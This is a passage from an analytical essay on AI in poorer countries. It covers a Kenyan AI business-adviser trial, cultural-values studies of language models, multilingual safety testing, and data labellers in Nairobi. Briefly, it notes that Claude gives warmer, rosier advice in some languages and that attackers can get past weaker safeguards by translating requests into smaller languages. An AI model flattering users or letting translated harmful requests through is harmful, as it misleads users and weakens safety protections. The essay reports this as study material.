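A discount could hurt profits. A trader who buys soap at 80 shillings and sells it at 100 makes 20 on each bar. Cutting the price by 10% halves that, so she must sell twice as many bars to earn the same profit.

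But discounts can't be the full explanation. In the control group, high performers' businesses were doing well, yet 55% of these owners mentioned discounts or advertising, about the same share as among low performers who had the adviser. The measure is also crude because it counts any description containing the word "offer", so an owner who wrote "I now offer phone repairs" would count as discounting.

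Poor judgement alone doesn't quite explain a loss either. Suppose the adviser makes five suggestions, of which one would raise profits by 10%, one would cut them by 10% and three would do nothing. An owner who picks one at random breaks even on average. For low performers to lose money, either most of the suggestions that affected profits were bad for them, or the bad ones appealed to them more. The second seems plausible, because a price cut can lower profits but needs no money up front, whereas a café owner has to buy gaming accessories before renting them out. If so, low performers may have lacked cash as much as judgement, and the trial can't separate the two.

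The team did not plan any of this text analysis in advance. It had planned to test other explanations with survey questions on topics such as management practices, time management and innovation, but found no consistent pattern. An early abstract on the SIE Workshop site said low performers did worse because they sought help with "much more challenging business tasks", an explanation the team later dropped. The current explanation fits the messages better, but nobody has tested it on new data.

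### How far to trust the split

The team did plan the split itself. It registered its analysis on 21 August 2023, about two weeks before the typical owner answered the first follow-up survey, and listed three ways of dividing the owners: earlier performance, gender and ChatGPT use. The adviser's effect differed only by earlier performance. The p-value for that difference is 0.03 after correcting for testing all three splits, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence.

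The plan also listed four ways of calculating the index. Two capped extreme answers at different levels, and the other two added a transformation similar to a logarithm. The results are weakest with the transformation. Otis and colleagues argue that it is unsuitable because it puts enormous weight on owners who report zero, such as those whose business has closed. That is a good reason, but it means the headline results use the versions that came out stronger.

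The estimated gain for high performers has shrunk across versions of the paper, from just over 20% in the early abstract to a little over 15% in the published version. The estimated loss for low performers has stayed between about 8% and 10%, and the gap between the two groups has fallen from 0.27 to a little over 0.20.

A separate check supports the basic finding. In the 2024 version, the team used machine learning to predict how much each owner would gain from the adviser, then split the owners into two halves by predicted gain. The adviser's estimated effect was 0.35 standard deviations in the half predicted to gain more and −0.27 in the other. The share of high performers was 34 percentage points higher in the half predicted to gain more.

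All of these results rely on what owners said they earned, and small businesses often keep poor records. The owners' answers for different periods don't match. After the adviser started, they reported average profits of 6,964 shillings for the past 7 days and 25,844 for the past 30. At the weekly rate, 30 days would bring in about 29,800 shillings, 15% more than they reported. For sales, the gap is 28%.

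Random errors like these are unlikely to have created the split, because they make an effect harder to detect and put some owners in the wrong half, which would tend to hide a gap between the halves. A bigger worry is that the adviser changed how owners answered. If it taught a low performer to write down her expenses, she might report lower profits without earning any less. But that can't explain lower sales, and the 2024 version found the same pattern in sales and profits separately.

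Two of the researchers, Otis and David Holtz, were paid contractors at OpenAI when the paper came out, but the result is hardly favorable to OpenAI's model.

The trial also ended too early to show whether the effects last. A milk seller who cuts prices and loses money may raise them again within a month. In another Kenyan experiment, business lessons sent by text message improved owners' knowledge and management at first, but these gains had disappeared a year after launch (Nordqvist 2026, *Text-message business training helped Kenyan entrepreneurs briefly, but gains faded*).

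### Does AI narrow gaps in skill?

Several earlier experiments in writing, consulting and customer support suggested that AI would help the weakest workers most. This is an attractive idea for poor countries, where skilled advisers are scarce.

The Kenyan result doesn't refute those studies, because the tasks differ. A weak writer who needs a press release can use the AI's draft as it stands. An owner who asks how to make more money gets a list of ideas, and has to use her own knowledge of customers, costs and competitors to work out which one suits her shop. Stronger pupils also gained more from the AI tutor in Nigeria.

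The economist Dan Björkegren, quoted in a World Bank blog post, says current AI tools "require substantial human guidance", which suits rich countries with plenty of trained staff. He argues that where few people have that training, AI that completes a whole task, such as developing a marketing strategy, could help less educated workers more than AI that assists with small parts of it. This is a fair challenge to the usual advice to keep a skilled person in charge, because many small businesses have no such person. But without one, nobody would be there to stop the AI when it made a bad decision. When Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7, a 2025 model, run a small shop in its office, the shop sold items at a loss and gave some away. Today's models are much stronger, but no published trial has tested whether they would make good decisions for a small shop in Kenya.

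### Newer advisers

GPT-4 is now more than three years old, and no trial in a poorer country has yet reported profit results for an adviser built on a newer model, though two are under way.

The first is in Uganda, a low-income country. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes a registered trial with 332 owners in and around Kampala, half of whom got a customised AI mentor that focuses on understanding customers and raising demand. The trial measures sales and profits, but it has about half as many owners as the Kenyan one. If it measures each owner as precisely, a gap between high and low performers as large as Kenya's, 0.27, would have an interval from about −0.02 to 0.56, so the trial could easily miss it.

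The second is in Tanzania, a lower-middle-income country, and uses a voice assistant that answers questions in Swahili over free phone calls. According to its AEA RCT Registry entry, 3,000 owners and would-be owners were split into four equal groups, which got the assistant, recorded lessons on credit, both, or neither. Comparing the groups should show whether open-ended answers have a larger effect than fixed lessons. But a comparison between two groups can detect only effects of about 0.23 standard deviations or more, and the team treats its results on income as exploratory.

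The ILO has turned its business materials into a WhatsApp adviser called SABY. By July 2026, 838 people had exchanged more than 64,000 messages with it, or about 76 each, according to *Africa’s Informal Businesses Need an AI Dividend They Can Count* (Tsipursky, 2026). Participants in the Kenyan trial seem to have used the ILO's guides far less, but nobody has reported whether SABY's users earn more.

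Otis and colleagues suggest giving the adviser more facts about each business and adding warnings about tactics that eat into profit. Educate!, which supports young entrepreneurs, is developing a coach along these lines. Users enter their sales and expenses every day, the software calculates their profit and flags missing costs, and human advisers are available for harder problems. Daily records would also give researchers better data than owners' memories of the past month. Holtz told Columbia Business School that the Kenyan adviser cost only a few dollars per person after development, and that the project was "just a few tweaks away" from helping most users. He also said there is some evidence that human coaches can help make up for an owner's lack of expertise, though they would add to the cost.

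Owners may not want to share the facts an AI adviser needs. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, describes a sales and marketing lead who would let ChatGPT draft an email but refused to give it the company's monthly sales.

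## Whose interests the deployed systems serve

Whose interests an AI system serves involves three separate questions: whether it helps the person using it, whose values its answers reflect, and whose needs determine what companies build, test and sell. A nurse in Nairobi, for example, could get sound advice from a chatbot even if it leans towards American ideas of family life and its maker earns very little in Kenya. Arguments about AI in poor countries often confuse these questions, for instance by treating low use in Malawi as proof that the technology is biased against Malawians.

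The trials in schools, clinics and small businesses tested whether a system helps, but not whose values it reflects or why its maker built it that way. Nearly all the research on values and priorities covers middle- and high-income countries, so applying it to low-income countries is partly guesswork.

### Whose opinions the models give

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic put survey questions to one of the company's own models. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, took 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's global surveys and the World Values Survey, which ask people in many countries about politics, religion and morality. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave each answer with the share of a country's respondents who chose it:

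similarity = average over questions of (1 − distance between the two sets of shares)

The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. If we treat the question as having only two answers, the similarity (1 minus the distance) is about 0.55 with the United States and 0.22 with Russia, so the model was closer to the Americans but still not much like them.

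Across all the questions, the model's answers were closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking in Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't bring its answers closer to the views of people who speak those languages. Naming a country did, but partly through stereotypes. When asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model assigned a 74% probability to "morally unacceptable", an answer that about 31% of Russians gave.

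That model is long obsolete, but asking the question in another language still does little to bring answers closer to local opinion. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to four newer models, covering 13 countries. When the models answered in English with no country named, their answers were between 0.31 and 0.37 away from each country's real answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much closer the models came than this baseline, and negative numbers mean the answers moved further from local opinion.

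| Model | Question in the local language | User says which country they are from | Model predicts how a person from there would answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.034 |

The models can predict local opinion better than their usual answers reflect it. GPT-5.4 closed about a fifth of the gap with local opinion when it had to predict people's answers, and almost none of it when the user only mentioned a country. Kenya was among the countries where prediction worked best, although the team tested Kenya only in English. None of the 13 countries is low-income.

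*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared AI models' estimates of social norms with survey data. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated how appropriate it is to do 15 ordinary things, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, in each of ten situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings. The models' estimates varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the real ratings did. The models were also poor at telling which societies were stricter, with an average correlation between 0.23 and 0.33.

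When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own picture of the United States. Real American ratings matched less closely, ranking between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies. Using local languages raised the correlations slightly, by 0.04 to 0.12, in the 16 societies where the team tried it. But Algerians and Saudis had answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and no model reproduced that difference in either language.

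*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet's answers to 55 survey questions with those of 90 nations and found them closest to the answers of Northern European and English-speaking countries. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a model's moral judgements changed with the language of the question, but the changes didn't reproduce the real differences between countries.

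How precisely anyone can measure this is another matter. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models the same ten survey questions many times, with different wording and random seeds, and calculated:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models

In 49 of 117 cases, rewording a question could change a model's answer more than switching to a different model would. A friendlier or blunter tone alone moved one model about as far on a map of world values as real countries are from each other. Yet all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, including four from Chinese developers, landed in the half of the map where people stress self-expression. I would therefore trust the broad Western lean and ignore any ranking of which model is most Western. The lean in Chinese models suggests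 that shared training text matters more than where a company is based.

### When the opinions become advice

People are more likely to ask a chatbot for advice than to ask it to fill in a survey. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, for users from ten countries. Two other models scored each reply from 1 (family and community first) to 5 (the individual first). Jeripity Venkata compared these scores with national survey answers on related subjects.

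The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the surveys implied. The gap was 0.82 in India and 1.85 in Nigeria, the widest of all. Both are lower-middle-income countries.

The Nigerian figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Some prompts indicated the user's country only through the language they were written in, which for Nigeria was English, so about a third of the Nigerian prompts gave the model no sign that the user was Nigerian. The measurement is also rough, since it uses survey answers about divorce as a proxy for views on arranged marriage, and the two scoring models' ratings matched only moderately.

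A user's interests can also differ from the national average opinion. The widest gap by topic, also 1.85 points, was on whether a woman should keep her career after marriage. A Nigerian woman who asks a chatbot about this may want support against her in-laws, but advice matched to the average Nigerian's opinion would favor their view. How closely a model matches a country's values therefore doesn't determine whether it helps the people who live there.

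The tone of Claude's advice can also vary by language. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* covers 309,815 conversations from May 2026 in the 20 most used languages on Claude.ai. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian, after adjustment for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. Anthropic gives the example of a business plan: somebody who asks for an opinion of it in Hindi could get a rosier impression than somebody who asks in Russian. Overly warm advice could lead a shopkeeper to spend money on a bad plan.

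Nobody has measured whether the differences between languages leave some users worse served. The differences were small compared with the variation between conversations, and The Decoder notes that a Claude model assigned the value labels. Anthropic also doesn't know how much variation its users want, since polite conversation differs between languages too. Measuring the effect would require asking speakers of each language what they want, then checking whether the warmer advice led to worse decisions.

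Better measures for Africa already exist. Afrobarometer researchers interview between 1,200 and 2,400 people in each of 39 African countries, and *SimBench* (2025) uses 213 of the survey's questions to test how well models simulate human answers. The Afrobarometer questions cover democracy and the economy more than family life, but using them would bring many low-income countries into the comparison.

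### Whom companies test for

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude lists lifting billions of people out of poverty among the things AI might help achieve.

The constitution also distinguishes the people Claude acts for from the people whose interests it should consider. Claude acts for Anthropic, the businesses that build on it and its users. It should avoid harming everyone else and treat them with care, but it doesn't take instructions from them. This second group includes a farmer without a phone and a patient whose nurse types the questions. The rule is reasonable for a single conversation, because an assistant has to take instructions from somebody, but it doesn't help decide which languages to make Claude good at. Anthropic says the constitution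 also doesn't specify how Claude's values should vary between languages.

The tests companies run are a better guide to their priorities than their mission statements. The test results published at release covered 13 languages for GPT-5 and 14 for Claude Mythos Preview. Both lists included two languages from sub-Saharan Africa, Swahili and Yoruba. The other 12 on the Claude list are five European languages and seven Asian ones (counting Arabic), and none of the 14 is spoken mainly in a low-income country.

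Claude Fable 5.1's published score uses Global MMLU, a broader benchmark that covers 42 languages. Nine of them are from sub-Saharan Africa, and four of those are spoken mainly in low-income countries: Amharic, Malagasy, Somali and Chichewa. But the score is a single average across languages, so it doesn't show speakers of any one language how well the model works for them.

Separate scores for each language are more useful, even when unflattering. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, about an open model for screening harmful text, lists one set of results in which Swahili scored 59.9. Bengali, the lowest-scoring of the twelve European and Asian languages listed with it, scored 71.5.

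Safety testing matters as much as exam scores, because a model that answers well in English may give dangerous answers in another language. The release documents for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra cover at length risks that would affect everyone. Anthropic reports on hacking ability and whether the model speeds up AI research, and OpenAI reports on how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. People in Malawi also benefit from avoiding an AI catastrophe, so this work isn't a sign of neglect, but it provides little evidence about whether Claude or ChatGPT would give a mother safe advice in Chichewa.

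Some evidence suggests that AI models are less safe in smaller languages. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI*, a position paper, argues that safety work often reaches other languages later than the model's abilities do, and relies on translated data and fewer human raters. Mustafa and Wu cite a benchmark on which safety scores were 55.85% in Chinese and 46.15% in Swahili.

Safety tests often measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, but a good score can mislead. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) examines this in Hausa, which people speak in Nigeria, Ghana and low-income Niger. It finds that refusal rates can't distinguish a model with good safety training from one whose Hausa is too weak to carry out the request. If a later version of the second model understood Hausa better but had no further safety training, it could become more dangerous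 while its exam scores improved.

Companies have a selfish reason to fix safeguards that are weaker in some languages, because an attacker anywhere can translate a request into one of those languages. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading laboratories founded, discusses how to test for this weakness. It notes that tests may need adapting to local norms as well as translating. But the brief is about weapons and cyberattacks, and closing those loopholes would protect companies and the public without necessarily improving advice about a child's fever.

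### Who labels the data

People in poorer countries also help make these systems. In January 2023, the magazine *TIME* reported that OpenAI had hired Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Nairobi, to label descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture to train a filter that would keep such text out of ChatGPT. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama said its rate also had to cover managers, quality checks and running costs. Workers described lasting distress from what they had read, and Sama ended the work months early, in February 2022.

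The labellers received 11% to 16% of the $12.50 hourly price. The contracts were worth about $200,000 in total, enough for 16,000 hours at that rate. If Sama's staff had worked all those hours, they would have earned at most $32,000 between them.

At those wages, a full-time year of 2,000 hours pays between $2,640 and $4,000, in a country where many people earn less. This is the usual defence of outsourcing, and I think it is fair about the wage. It is a poor defence of the conditions, because psychological care costs little compared with what OpenAI was already paying, and a labeller who needs it for years afterwards can't pay for it on $2 an hour.

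Moderators and labellers in Nairobi voted in May 2023 to form a union, and labellers set up their own association in 2025. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that content moderators who had worked for Meta through an outsourcing company could sue Meta in Kenya. The ruling matters for labellers because they also work through outsourcing companies for the firms whose models they improve. It settles where workers can sue but doesn't set their pay.

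For the Anthropic model that Durmus and colleagues studied, most of the people who judged which answers were helpful were North Americans, whose demographics roughly matched the US census. At OpenAI, Kenyans did a different job on ChatGPT. They marked the text that the filter should block, which gave them no say in what a good answer looks like.

Even so, low pay for labellers doesn't show that ChatGPT serves Kenyan users badly. A Kenyan student can learn from a chatbot that badly paid Kenyan workers helped make safer.

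### What young people ask for

Few surveys have asked people in poorer countries what they want from AI. The charity Restless Development ran one, *Work, Study & Leisure in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Cambridge. It collected 1,864 responses in March 2026, and the analysis concentrates on eight African countries, India and Nepal, with the United Kingdom for comparison. Of the ten poorer countries, only Sierra Leone and Uganda are low-income.

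Respondents to the youth survey were aged 18 to 35, and most lived in towns and had finished secondary school or university. About two-thirds used AI every day. Microsoft's regional estimate for Uganda is that 7.6% of working-age people use AI at all, so the respondents are clearly not typical Ugandans. In South Africa, a survey by the Global Center on AI Governance and the Human Sciences Research Council found that around two-thirds of people had a very limited grasp of what "AI" means. The youth survey therefore reflects what keen, connected young people want, the group companies are most likely to hear from anyway.

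Nearly 80% of respondents expect AI to improve their education, and half expect better work prospects within five years, although only 14% earn money directly from AI tools so far. According to the survey team's article in Stuff, more than half of respondents in every African country surveyed except Nigeria said that high data costs limited their use. Many asked for tools that work in their languages and fit their lives. Some called the current ones "Americanised", and a Ugandan woman said that AI barely knows the spelling and grammar of Luganda.

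People who used AI every day worried about it more than those who didn't, above all about who owns their data and how much power AI companies have. In most of the ten countries, young women were more concerned than young men. An overwhelming majority wanted governments, not technology companies, to set the rules on AI and privacy. These answers suggest that people in poor countries want more than just getting more AI sooner. AI companies can do little about their demand for cheaper internet data, but only someone with training data and computing power can meet the demand for AI that works better in Luganda.

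### Three explanations for the neglect

People who accept all this evidence can still disagree about what causes the pattern. One explanation is that companies focus on paying customers, so poor people get less attention without anybody wishing them harm. Suppose two languages have 10 million speakers each, one in a rich country where 10% of speakers pay $20 a month for an AI service, and the other in a poor country where 1% pay $5 a month. The first language would bring in $240 million a year and the second $6 million. A company that spent $10 million improving its service in each would profit from the first and lose money on the second.

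Another explanation is that AI is spreading slowly, as new technologies usually do. They start with the rich, get cheaper and reach everyone else later, as mobile phones did. On this view, the remedy is mostly to wait. A third explanation is that the organisation using a model decides whom it serves. A ministry or clinic chooses the task, writes the instructions, trains the staff and pays the bill, and the laboratory only supplies the model.

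| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies follow paying customers | Quality and features improve first where people can pay | Subscriptions at $20 a month; Yoruba and Chichewa behind European languages | Large gains in Yoruba and Swahili before their speakers paid much |
| Ordinary slow spread | Gaps close as models improve and get cheaper | Swahili nearly level with European languages on exams | The ratio of use between North and South barely moved in a year |
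| Local organisations decide | One model has different effects in different hands | Kenya's clinical assistant did much more after the clinics coached their staff | Organisations can't change a model's languages, or its owner's rules |

The customer explanation fits the evidence on price better than the evidence on language. Companies greatly improved their models' Yoruba while earning little from its speakers, perhaps because models carry knowledge over from English with almost no extra training. A sharper test would compare two languages with similar amounts of text online, one spoken in a rich country and one in a poor one. If models were consistently better in the rich country's language, money would be the likely reason. If they were equally good, the shortage of text would explain most of the gap. Donors complicate the customer explanation, because a foundation that pays for work on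 Chichewa is also a customer.

Slow spread explains exam scores best, but it explains values badly. In Eriksson and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 was no better than the older GPT-5 at capturing differences between societies. It showed 43% of the real variation, against 49% for GPT-5, and its correlation with the surveys was 0.24, against 0.27. Two models can't settle a trend, but these results show no sign that newer versions fix the problem by themselves. Cheaper models also don't lower the price of a phone.

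The best trials support the third explanation. In the Turkish school trial, better instructions alone reduced the harm that GPT did. India's agriculture ministry decided to send farmers monsoon forecasts by text, which no AI company would have done for them. But the organisations that deploy AI also depend on decisions made elsewhere. Meta changed its terms and removed general chatbots from WhatsApp's business tools, and a clinic in Rwanda can't improve a model's Kinyarwanda by writing better instructions. Most people who use AI in poorer countries also use a free chatbot directly, without going through any such organisation.

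I think all three explanations are partly right. Customers best explain what companies charge and which languages they report, slow spread explains the pace of improvement on exams, and local organisations mostly explain whether a particular project helped.

Low use is consistent with all of them, but it would also occur if Malawians had no phones, preferred to ask a neighbour, or had tried a chatbot and found it useless. Showing that a system acts against people would require evidence that its users end up worse off, and ideally that somebody else gains from it. The Kenyan business adviser meets the first condition for its weaker users, whose profits fell, but not the second, because nobody profited from their losses. People can also lose out when their competitors have a useful tool that they lack, but the remedy for that is access, whereas the remedy for a harmful tool is to change or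 withdraw it.

High use doesn't prove that a system serves its users well either. The free tier is the version to watch, because it is the only one most people in low-income countries could afford and in some places it now carries adverts. OpenAI says that these don't influence ChatGPT's answers. If adverts arrive in Malawi or Uganda, outsiders could check this by repeatedly asking the same question about maize pests before and after a pesticide company starts advertising, and counting how often the answers recommend its spray.
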